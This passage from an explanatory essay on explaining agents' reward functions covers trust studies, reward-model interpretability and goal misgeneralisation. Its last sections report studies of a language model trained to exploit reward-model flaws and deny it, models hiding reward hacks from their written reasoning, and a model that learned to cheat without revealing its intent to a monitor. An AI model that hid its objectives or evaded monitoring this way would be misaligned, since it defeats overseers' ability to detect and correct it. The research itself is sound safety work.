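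The participants who let the mug tilt show that people readily accept the robot's choice of what to attend to. Those participants knew all four objectives, and the robot listed them all. A teacher who is still working out what they want could be easier to sway. If the robot lists only steps, laptops and people, they may correct those three weights and never think to mention the rug.

Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could name the features it is uncertain about and ask whether they matter. That would help with indifference, but not with a missing feature. Showing the planned route gives the teacher a better chance to notice a missing feature. A partner who sees the robot about to carry coffee across the rug can object, even if the robot has no feature for rugs. People often misdiagnosed the problem after a rollout, but they were looking for a fault in one of four known features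 rather than for a missing feature. A robot could name the feature it is unsure about, show the route it would take, and ask whether anything else is wrong with the route.

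## Does explaining the reward lead to justified trust and better teamwork?

Even if the coffee robot has learned its partner's preferences well, the partner still has to decide whether to leave it alone with a full cup, and that depends partly on trust. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention to use the Robot?* takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's review of research on trust in automation. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

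Reliance is a person's behavior, such as sending the robot or following its advice. People sometimes rely on a machine they distrust because they have no alternative. Calibration means matching trust and reliance to how trustworthy the agent is.

Suppose the partner decides before each of ten trips whether to send the robot or carry the coffee themselves. On eight trips the robot would take a route they approve of, and on the other two it would pass too close to a colleague. A partner who always sends the robot relies on it too much on two trips, and one who never sends it relies on it too little on eight. A well-calibrated partner carries the coffee only on the two trips where the robot would go wrong. A trust rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't measure whether the partner knows which trips those are.

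It matters when people rely on AI too little as well as when they rely on it too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review that found too little reliance to be more common, although this varied with context. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends reducing excessive trust by revealing when the robot may fail, and increasing insufficient trust by demonstrating what it can do.

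### Trust in ability and trust in aims

A partner who has watched the robot carry a hundred cups without hitting a wall or spilling has good reason to trust its steering, but may still not know what it would do beside a person. With a weight of 4 on people, it would pass next to a colleague if that saved six steps.

Psychologists make a similar distinction about trust between people. *Facial Anthropomorphic Trustworthiness Scale for Social Robots* uses a three-part scheme by Mayer and his colleagues: ability, benevolence and integrity. For the coffee robot, ability covers steering and detecting obstacles. Benevolence corresponds to whether its weights properly account for the people around it, and integrity to whether it acts on the weights it reports.

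An action explanation mainly helps a partner judge the robot's ability. If the robot reports that it went around because its camera detected a laptop, the partner can look for the laptop and, if there isn't one, learn that the camera is unreliable. The partner learns only a little about the robot's aims, because the same explanation would be true for any laptop weight above 1.

The weights show the partner what the agent is aiming for, which helps them judge whether to trust it in situations they haven't seen. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) argues that knowing an agent's values can help someone decide how far to trust it in a new situation, where past experience is no guide. If you and your architect both value beauty, you can trust them with a building they have never designed before. But the weights don't show how capable the agent is. A robot with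 a weight of 4 on people will still pass too close to a colleague if its camera doesn't detect them.

### Explaining the part of the reward a partner has missed

Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, built a robot that corrects its partner's understanding of a shared task. The robot has the true reward function. When its partner acts badly, it assumes that the partner is planning well but doesn't know about part of the reward.

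The robot first works out how someone would act for each combination of reward components they might know, then finds the combination that best fits what the partner has done. It simulates what will happen if the partner carries on, and what would happen if they learned about one more component, trying each one they seem to be missing. It picks the component that would improve the result most, and interrupts to explain it only if the expected benefit outweighs the downside of interrupting.

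Suppose a new colleague carries the coffee in room A and takes the short route past the laptop. They may or may not know about each of the reward's three components, so there are eight combinations they might know. The robot would infer that they know about steps but not about the laptop, since they would then count a penalty of 6 for the short route and 8 for the detour. The robot would tell them about the laptop, because that would change their route and lower its true penalty from 9 to 8. Telling them about the weight on people would change nothing, because nobody is there.

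This method treats each component as either known or unknown. If the colleague knew about the laptop but gave it a weight of only 0.5, they would still take the short route, and the robot would tell them something they already knew. Tabrez and colleagues also point out that their method can't detect a reward the person has imagined, and that the number of combinations grows too quickly for complicated tasks.

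In one experiment, 26 people each played a version of Sudoku with a robot, using coloured blocks. The person and the robot each filled three rows of a six-by-six board. No colour could appear twice in the same row, and blocks of the same colour could not touch, even diagonally. When someone chose a block that would make the game impossible to finish, the robot warned them before they placed it. It gave some people only the warning, but also told others which rule they would eventually break.

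Eight of the ten games in which the robot gave only a warning ended in failure, compared with two of the ten in which it also gave a reason. Tabrez and colleagues had not predicted this difference and report no significance test, but Fisher's exact test on these counts gives p = 0.02. Participants who got only a warning often commented that they hadn't believed the robot because the move looked valid to them. Of the two who failed despite being given a reason, one had been too absorbed in the game to listen, and the other had begun to treat the robot as a competitor.

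People rated the robot as more helpful when it gave a reason than when it gave only a warning (p < 0.009), but their ratings of its intelligence (p = 0.225) and sociability did not differ significantly. The remaining six people heard no warnings because they made no mistakes. They rated the robot as less helpful and less intelligent than the people who heard reasons did, but this comparison is hard to interpret because they ended up in their group by playing well, not by random assignment.

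This is good evidence that giving a reason can improve teamwork, but weaker evidence about reward explanations in particular. Participants had learned the rules beforehand, so the robot was reminding them of a known rule at the moment it mattered. Its message also explained why one move was bad, as an action explanation would. Trust came up only in participants' comments. One wrote that the robot had been easy to trust when it gave reasons, but still called their own move the right one. Because the robot's warnings were always correct, the experiment could not show whether people would have resisted an incorrect warning that came with a reason.

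### Explanations from a robot that makes mistakes

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) included a robot that deserved less trust. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't observe the state directly and must estimate it from its sensors. The researchers wrote sentence templates for parts of the POMDP, including the robot's sensor readings, its confidence in its conclusions, the likely outcomes and the rewards.

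In the study's online game, a person and a robot searched eight buildings in a town. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous. The person then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the search had to start again. One version of the robot was always right, while the other sometimes declared a dangerous building safe because its faulty camera missed gunmen.

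Each person worked with one version of the robot, which gave either no explanation or one of three kinds. The researchers analysed the results of 202 people. These are the averages for the robot with the faulty camera:

| Explanation | Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Readings from two sensors | 4.28 | 74.0% | 43.0% |
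| Readings from three sensors | 6.07 | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Confidence as a percentage | 6.15 | 91.9% | 97.0% |

The third sensor was a microphone. If the camera detected nobody but the microphone picked up a hostile conversation, the person could put on the gear even though the robot had classified the building as safe. The confidence figure helped similarly because it dropped when the sensor readings conflicted. With only the camera and a chemical sensor, people might realise the camera was faulty but still not know whether a particular building was safe.

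Wang and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on trust or decisions when the robot was always right. With the faulty robot, where people had something to gain from an explanation, readings from three sensors and confidence figures each improved both trust and decisions. When the researchers combined the results for the two robots, both kinds of explanation raised trust significantly but not the share of correct decisions. The combined results alone could mislead, because no kind of explanation raised trust without also improving decisions with either robot.

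The trust ratings are still hard to interpret. People who saw confidence figures rated the faulty robot's ability at 6.15, close to the average of 6.46 for the robot that never made a mistake, even though the faulty robot's camera was no better than before. They may have been rating the robot's whole message, including the low confidence that warned them to be careful. If so, they relied on it appropriately while giving a rating that looks too high. They also reported a better understanding of how the robot made decisions, although a confidence percentage gives almost no information about that.

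Two features of the study's design may have made the explanations look more helpful than they were. Wang and colleagues added the two useful kinds of explanation in a second round, with new participants, after the readings from two sensors had failed to help. They also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had worked with a robot that gave explanations. If these people found the explanations tiresome, leaving them out would make the results look better.

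The experiment also provides little evidence about reward explanations. One template described the expected rewards in words, for example that a building would be dangerous without protective gear and that "the protective gear will slow you down a little". Sentences like these appeared only in the explanation that also gave readings from two sensors, and that explanation didn't help. This doesn't show that reward information is useless, because the explanations also differed in their sensor information and the sentences didn't explain how the robot weighed safety against time. The survey also asked about benevolence and integrity, but the researchers analysed only trust in ability, which their explanations were meant to affect.

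### A robot that adopts its partner's priorities

Whether a robot's aims suit its partner can affect trust even if nobody explains them. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this with a similar search game. At each of 40 sites, a robot recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle protected the person's health but took about 15 seconds to deploy. The robot's reward function had one weight for health and one for time, and each person had their own view of how much health and time should count.

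Every participant completed three missions. In one, the robot assumed that the person shared its reward weights. In another, it learned the person's weights to predict what they would do but still based its recommendations on its own. In the third, it learned the person's weights and adopted them.

In the first experiment, with 30 students, the robot started with a good estimate based on earlier participants. Adapting to each person made no significant difference to trust. The students said they were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the one that didn't learn (p = 0.012), perhaps because its changing recommendations made it less predictable.

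In the second experiment, with 24 students, the robot started with no useful estimate. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for the adaptive robot, compared with 0.42 for the robot that didn't learn and 0.45 for the one that learned but didn't adapt. People followed about 36 of the adaptive robot's 40 recommendations, compared with 28 or 29 for the others. They also thought they performed better with it, but the team's performance, measured by each person's own priorities, did not improve significantly.

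People could see the threat level and how much time each option would take, so they could make good decisions without the robot. The adaptive robot more often recommended what they would have done anyway. Its aims may have deserved more trust, but following its recommendations more often did not clearly improve the results.

However, a person may trust an agent even when its aims differ from theirs. In simulations, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* found that mismatched weights reduced trust mainly when threats were common, and that trust stayed high when threats were rare. Similarly, the coffee robot's partner could trust it for months in an empty office, whether its weight on people was 4 or 0.5, because nobody would be sitting near its route.

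Trust could also be low when the robot's weights matched the person's, as it generally was when the simulated person and robot were both extremely cautious. The robot recommended protection against possible danger, but the simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome, so the precaution looked like a waste of time if a site turned out to be empty. Explaining the weights might help by showing that the robot was following the person's priorities. Bhat and colleagues didn't test this, and in the chapter's account of the second experiment, participants were not told which kind of robot they were working with.

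A related study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* gave a robot either a correct or an incorrect assumption about its partner's attitude to risk. The incorrect assumption significantly reduced both reward and the number of completed tasks, with simulated partners and with people. So how well a robot understands its partner's priorities can also affect performance, at least when the two have to coordinate their actions.

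### Stating a priority after a refusal

A more recent experiment measured trust after a robot stated one of its priorities. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that helped with the larger fires. Halfway through, the robot refused to come right away because it was helping someone else leave the building, out of the player's sight. It told half the players only that it was busy, and the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first.

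| Average trust (1–10) | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Stated priority | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust initially fell even among people who heard the explanation, but it then recovered almost completely. The two groups' trust differed significantly at the end (p = 0.026). Ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team also rose among people who heard the explanation and fell among the others. These ratings are closer to measuring trust in the robot's aims than trust in its ability.

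A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, produced a less clear result. Trust fell by 6.35 points with the short message (p = 0.047) and by 5.79 with the explanation (p = 0.090). These falls are almost the same size, so the questionnaire provides little evidence of a difference between the groups. Webb and colleagues take this as further support for the explanation because only the fall in the short-message group was significant.

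The robot's message explained one refusal and showed that evacuating people came before fighting that fire, but the robot didn't tell players how large a fire would have to be to change that order. The message was true, but players had no way of knowing that. A robot wasting time elsewhere could have sent the same message, and trust would probably have recovered just as well. The study measured only the trust that players reported. Some fires required the robot, so players had to keep relying on it whether or not they trusted it.

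### When explanations raise trust in wrong advice

Explanations may raise trust whether or not an agent deserves it, and research on AI advice supports this worry. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people answered questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to follow its recommendations, even when they were wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses the experiment and reports that explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, with no clear improvement overall.

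A team's overall accuracy can hide overreliance on the AI. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people who also saw the outcomes an AI system predicted seemed to override fewer of its wrong recommendations (about 29%). Yet accuracy was between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three conditions, because people who followed the AI more often also accepted more of its correct recommendations. To find out whether people rely on an agent appropriately, researchers have to examine its correct and incorrect recommendations separately.

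Other studies have found no general increase in trust or reliance. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation among 286 people who answered multiple-choice questions with suggestions from an agent. People who found the agent more explainable also trusted it more, but explanations did not change how often people followed its suggestions. It is unclear which came first, since trusting an agent may also make it seem easier to understand.

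An explanation can lower trust in a system that deserves it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from agents designed around beliefs, desires and intentions. Contrastive explanations raised trust in a trustworthy system, but full explanations led to lower trust than no explanation, possibly because they were too long or complicated. A complete list of the office robot's eight weights might also lower the trust of a partner in a hurry.

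### Checking a stated objective against behaviour

Unlike a reason for one piece of advice, an agent's stated objective lets its human partner predict what it will do in many other situations. If the stated objective is false, the agent's later behaviour can reveal this.

Suppose the coffee robot reports a weight of 4 on people but really uses 0.5. The partner can test the report with an empty cup by asking a colleague to sit beside one cell of a six-step route and making sure that the only detour takes eight steps. With a weight of 4, the route past the colleague would have a penalty of 10 and the detour only 8, so the robot should take the detour. With a weight of 0.5, the route past the colleague has a penalty of 6.5, so the robot takes it, which shows that the report was wrong.

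Such tests give only a range, as with the laptop weight. If the robot went round the colleague in this room, the weight would be at least 2, and if it passed the colleague when the detour takes twelve steps, the weight would be at most 6. That range may be precise enough for an office. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* proposes a similar approach for robots in general, with a structured first session in which people experience a robot's limits before using it unsupervised.

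An action explanation such as "there was a colleague in the way" lets the partner look for a colleague, but it doesn't give them a definite prediction to test.

But a stated objective protects people from misplaced trust only if they check it, and checking takes effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, studied when people use explanations to verify an AI system's answers rather than just accept them. To check the coffee robot's objective, its partner has to add up penalties and arrange a suitable room. Many people would probably hear that being beside a person counts as much as four steps, find it reassuring, and never test it. None of the experiments on misplaced trust described here used a reward explanation, so the advantage of being able to check one rests on argument rather than experiment.

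### The comparison still to be made

None of these experiments directly compared explaining an agent's reward function with explaining its actions and then measured whether people relied on the agent when they should. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) came fairly close. People read conversations in which a robot justified its actions by citing the rules it followed, including which rules an alternative would have broken and why that would have been worse. The type of explanation had a significant effect on trust (p = 0.005), but the difference between these justifications and one of the two simpler kinds of explanation fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). The researchers asked people how much they trusted the robot to obey norms in a principled way, which doesn't show whether people would have known when to step in.

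Merker and colleagues did not measure trust in their study of a robot that asks for help with its reward. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that existing trust surveys, which were developed for human teams or for automation, may not capture what is specific to teams of people and autonomous agents.

A direct comparison would also need a robot whose aims don't deserve trust. Wang and colleagues could have built one by lowering the weight on the human's health in their robot's reward function, which they note would make it more willing to send people into danger to finish sooner. But their experiment varied only the robot's ability.

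Researchers could give half the participants a coffee robot with a weight of 4 on people and the other half one with a weight of 0.5, both with perfect steering. Both robots would take the detour in room A, and both could truthfully explain that the short route passes the laptop. Participants could tell which robot they had only if they heard the weights. The researchers could then ask them to choose, room by room, whether to send the robot or carry the coffee themselves. If explaining the weights worked, participants with the 0.5 robot would trust its aims less than before and carry the coffee more often when a colleague was sitting near the route.

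## Is the reward function still the objective when the agent is a trained neural network?

The coffee robot's reward function is a list of three weights that a person can read, and the robot plans with that list, so the weights are its objective. If an agent is built from neural networks, a person may not be able to read its reward function, and the agent may not plan with it.

The reward may itself be a network, which takes in a situation and outputs a score without any named features. Explaining it then means first finding out what it rewards. Separately, the agent may be a network that the reward trained. A planner consults its reward function whenever it chooses a route, but a trained network goes on acting as training shaped it, even if somebody deletes the reward function afterwards. These problems can occur apart. Designers could train a network with the coffee robot's three readable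 weights, or give a planner a reward that nobody can read. (Learning the reward as a tree would help only with the unreadable reward.)

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The best-known unreadable rewards are those developers use to train chatbots. Nobody can write down the weights for a good answer, so developers collect comparisons. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a typical comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. People labeled an early dataset about helpful and harmless dialogue, and AI systems labeled a larger, cheaper one. A reward model is a neural network trained on such labels to score any response. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the part that outputs words with one that outputs a single number.

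The score r has to predict which response the labeller preferred:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the noisy choice model again. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, the same as the chance of the detour in room A, where the two penalties also differ by one. Training adjusts the network to minimize −log P for the labels in the data. For a one-point lead, −log P is 0.31 if the labeller preferred the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if they didn't. The developers then train a second language model to write responses that score highly.

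Only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt affect this formula, so a score means little on its own, as Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. The comparisons used in training also don't fully determine which responses the network scores highly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some biases to the language model the reward model was built from, and finds that they persist even when the training data are the same.

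A pair of scores explains little, as an example in *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The prompt asks which of a cheetah, an elephant and a rabbit are predators and which are prey. One response labels each animal separately, notes that the elephant is neither, and scores 5.1. The other answers in one sentence, calls the elephant prey, and scores 1.4. By the formula, the reward model's scores imply a probability of about 97% that people prefer the first response, but they don't show whether the facts or the layout made the difference.

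### Changing the behaviour and comparing the scores

One way to find out what a learned reward function rewards is to change the agent's behaviour and see how the reward changes. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) does this for a simulated rescuer in a burning building, using a neural reward function trained on 1,000 expert demonstrations. Each explanation shows two short trajectories that start in the same state and then diverge, with the average reward for each. In the paper's illustrative example, a car earns +4 for driving straight on and +2 for swerving, so a person might guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

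Their software picks pairs by six criteria, including that the rewards should differ a lot, the trajectories should otherwise be similar, and each pair should add something to the ones already shown. To test the explanations, the researchers trained another neural network, as a stand-in for a human, on 800 pairs and had it predict the rewards of unseen trajectories. It learned significantly more from pairs chosen by their best search method than from pairs chosen by a simpler method (p < 0.001), and much less from random pairs. Even so, the correlation between its predictions and the true scores never exceeded 0.60.

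This was difficult partly because the learned reward was noisy and often scored apparently similar situations differently. A person is also unlikely to study 800 pairs, or to track the 46 measurements the stand-in received for each trajectory. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether the explanations inform people. In the thesis behind the paper, Wehner (2023) hoped that people would use the explanations to spot a flaw in a learned reward and correct it with new demonstrations.

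Averaging reward per step can also make the worse route look better. In room B, the short route averages −1.5 per step and the detour −1, but the short route totals −9 and the detour −12. Wehner and colleagues' best method avoids comparing routes of different lengths by showing the same number of steps for both. But the coffee robot's partner would then see only the first half of the detour and wouldn't learn that it has six more steps.

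Jiang and colleagues make similar changes to text. For each of 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, they have a language model find the words in a response that bear on the attribute, then rewrite the response around those words to make the preferred response worse or the other one better. An edit that reverses the reward model's preference is a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is a semifactual. In their example, a pupil asks for advice about exams. Making the better answer vague lowers its score, but not below that of the other answer, while making it encourage cheating reverses the preference. By repeating this for many comparisons, they estimate how sensitive a reward model is to each attribute.

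The 15 attributes came from people and language models, not from the reward model. If the reward model rewards something that isn't on the list, none of the method's edits would reveal it, just as the coffee robot couldn't ask about a rug it had no feature for.

### Training a network to explain the scores

He and colleagues use a small language model as the explainer. It reads two scored responses and, instead of using the list, writes its own descriptions of what the reward model preferred, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

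The researchers first had GPT-4o write descriptions for many pairs, and trained the small model to imitate them. This taught it the format, but a plausible description can still be wrong about the reward model. The researchers therefore had the small model produce several candidates for each pair and tested them. Another language model added the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reward model then scored the edited versions. A description passed if adding the behaviour raised the score and removing it lowered the score. The researchers then trained the small model to favour descriptions that passed.

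They tested the result on 300 new pairs, with three descriptions each. These are the results for one reward model:

| Source of the descriptions | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered it | Both | Identified the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| Explainer after imitation only | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% | 73.6% |
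| Explainer after training on test results | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

A language model read a description and chose the response that fitted it better. The last column shows how often it chose the response with the higher score.

Training on the test results clearly helped the explainer pass the same kind of test, but just over half of its descriptions still failed at least one part. Its advantage over GPT-4o was smaller for two other reward models, where it passed both parts 41% and 43% of the time, compared with 35% and 38% for GPT-4o.

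A description can pass this test and still be wrong, because an edit can change more than the description mentions. In one example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the description is that the reward model prefers a direct answer before any background. To test this, the software added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a confused response that described cattle as having wings, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the added sentence also corrected a mistake, so the reward model may have been rewarding accuracy rather than directness.

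In another example, the prompt is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 for v, and the right answer is −1. One response works through several steps and gets 24, while the other just states 4. Both are wrong, but the first scores 4.8 and the second 2.4. The explainer attributed the higher score to the step-by-step working, and the score fell by 3.6 when the software removed the steps. From this description, a designer can learn that the reward model sometimes rewards a response for looking mathematical.

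He and colleagues used 50 pairs to compile a list of six features that one reward model seemed to reward without good reason, including padding, needlessly formal language and unsupported margins of error. They added these features to responses that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better response. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary comparison data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the explanations. Its score on a test of general judgement fell slightly, from 63.5 to 62.2.

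Language models wrote all the edits and judged all the descriptions, so these results can't show how well people would understand a reward model after reading its description. The descriptions also leave out how much each quality counts toward the reward. A reader may learn that a reward model gives higher scores for both accuracy and polish and still not know which counts more when they conflict.

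### Estimating weights for named properties

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimated such weights by regression. They used 160,800 pairs of responses from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A language model labelled each response for 19 properties, two of which were the intended values. The others included eloquence, positive tone and breaking privacy. The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

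r = α + Σ β_k t_k + error

Here t_k is 1 if the response has property k and 0 if it doesn't, and β_k is the estimated weight. α differs from pair to pair and accounts for the effect of the prompt.

They compared versions of a reward model from before and after its developers trained it on this dataset. The weight on harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. The earlier version scored harmless text lower than otherwise similar harmful text, and the later version scored harmless text about two points higher, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, and a designer would welcome both changes.

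This list describes the average effect of each property across the dataset. Although it looks like the coffee robot's weights, the network doesn't use it to calculate scores, so a new response can have all the right properties and still get a low score. In 26% of pairs, the later version of the reward model gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier version had agreed with people and the later one didn't.

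Some of those disagreements may come from flaws in the dataset. Where both versions of the reward model disagreed with the human choice, the language model that labelled the properties agreed with the human only 34% of the time. It also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. But Revel and colleagues also found that some of its labels were unstable, and the language model and the reward model could be making the same mistakes.

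They also had a language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with people fell by three percentage points. Of the five properties tested, only a change in how positive a response sounded had a significant effect. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the response people preferred became less cheerful.

### Finding features inside the network

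Researchers can look for features in the network's own calculations instead of choosing properties in advance. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model around this idea. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal numbers as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. Each feature is meant to stand for one recognisable thing.

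Zhang and colleagues used 16 times as many features as there were internal numbers, and allowed only a small fixed number to be active at once. For the larger of their two language models, that comes to 65,536 features with at most 192 active. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary text, placed it halfway through the language model and discarded the later layers. The score is then a weighted sum:

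r = Σ w_i z_i

Here z_i is how strongly feature i is active and w_i is its weight. This has the same form as the coffee robot's reward, and the software calculates the score this way, so the list of weights is exact. Calculating the scores this way didn't make them worse. The model got 73.6 on a standard test of reward models, ahead of 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for a conventional reward model with more parameters.

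The meaning of the features is much less certain. The researchers had GPT-4o describe each feature based on the passages that activated it. It called one feature with a positive weight "ethical considerations", but one of the three passages shown for it is a polite offer to answer further questions, so the feature may respond to courtesy. Another feature, with a negative weight, concerns harmful advice, and its passages on credit card theft and destroying evidence fit that description well.

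Changing a feature's weight is a stronger test of what the feature does than reading its label. Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight. Scores for safe answers to safety questions rose, while other scores hardly changed. This shows that the feature affects the intended cases, but it doesn't show what the other 65,535 features do.

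*SAFER* (2025) also uses sparse autoencoders, to look for features related to safety in existing reward models, and *SparseRM* (2025) uses them to build smaller reward models. None of this work removes the problem of workload, because people already found it demanding to read complete lists of far fewer features, and a different set of up to 192 may be active for each response.

### When the reward only trained the agent

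Suppose a designer uses the coffee robot's three penalties to train a neural network to carry coffee. The training rooms all resemble room A and have nobody in them. Whenever the network goes round the laptop, it loses 8 instead of 9, so training makes it more likely to go round next time.

A network that had learned to weigh steps against laptops would do perfectly in these rooms, and so would one that had learned to go round every laptop and ignore people. Training can't favour one over the other, because both earn the same reward in every training room.

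| Situation | Best route under the training reward | Route of a network that always goes round laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Room A | Detour (8 against 9) | Detour |
| Room B | Past the laptop (9 against 12) | Detour |
| Room A, with a colleague beside one cell of the detour | Past the laptop (9 against 12) | Detour, past the colleague |

If the designer truthfully gives the partner all three weights and the network is the second kind, the partner will predict the wrong route in the last two situations. A partner who had never heard the weights and expected the robot to go round laptops would be right every time. The last row is also a safety problem, because a partner who has heard that a person counts as much as four steps might leave the robot alone near a colleague, although that penalty never affected its training.

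Even a partner who knows the reward function and does the arithmetic perfectly can't reliably predict a trained network's actions from it. This adds to the earlier problem that the partner couldn't work out the reward from the robot's actions.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, contains the standard demonstration. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which it earned reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

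In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so it was worth collecting every key. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still collected more keys than it could use. The explanation "It earns reward for opening chests" would have described the reward correctly but been little help in predicting this behaviour.

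Varied training can help. In CoinRun, the problem became much less common when the researchers placed the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels. But they already knew to separate the coin from the end of the level. The designer of the coffee robot would have to think of including people in the training, as well as laptops that take a long detour to avoid.

### An audit of a hidden objective

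These were small agents in simple games. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment with a language model. They deliberately gave the model an aim that its users wouldn't expect, which was to exploit flaws in reward models.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models. One was that reward models give recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, leaving out the other five, but the finished model exploited those too. It had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, rather than just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

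Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how it had been trained. Three teams had its weights (the network's internal numbers) and its training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used a sparse autoencoder to look for relevant features inside the network. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

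The result is encouraging for developers but less so for users, who are usually in the fourth team's position. Even for developers, a real case might be harder than this test. The training data contained documents that explicitly described the biases, and an objective that arose by accident might leave no such evidence. The test also covered only one model, whose makers had planted its objective.

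### Specifications, self-descriptions and written reasoning

The coffee robot's partner can ask for its list of reward weights, but someone working with a language model has no such list and has to rely on other accounts of its aims.

The most official account is a published specification of how the model should behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) cites a version of the Model Spec dated 18 August 2026. Such a document can cover far more than a few weights, but it states what the developer wants, and the model may behave differently. The training reward may not match the document, as with the reward model that favoured padding, or the trained model may learn something other than what the reward favoured, like the agent in CoinRun. A specification is therefore more useful as a standard to test a model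 against than as a description of what the model is trying to do.

A user can also ask the model about its objective, and the answer may contain real information. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices that never described the choices as risky. When asked about themselves, the models said they were inclined to take risks. But Anthropic's experiment shows that training can also teach a model to deny its objective. Chatbots learn from conversations, so they can write the user's side as well as their own. When the researchers had the model write as the user, it still disclosed things that it wouldn't disclose as the assistant.

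Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this may reveal an aim that isn't apparent from the answer. But like the coffee robot's verbal rationalisation, the text may not reflect what produced the decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by training models on tasks with a flaw that earned reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six kinds of task they mentioned it in less than 2% of their written reasoning. In those five, a user who read the reasoning would almost never have learned what the models were aiming for.

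A model's reasoning can reveal more when a task requires many written steps. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor caught more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was harder to monitor. A method of checking that worked on one model may therefore not work as well on its successor.

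### Testing the stated objective

All these accounts could be wrong, but people can still derive predictions from a stated objective and test them on a trained network, just as the coffee robot's partner could test the robot's reported weights.

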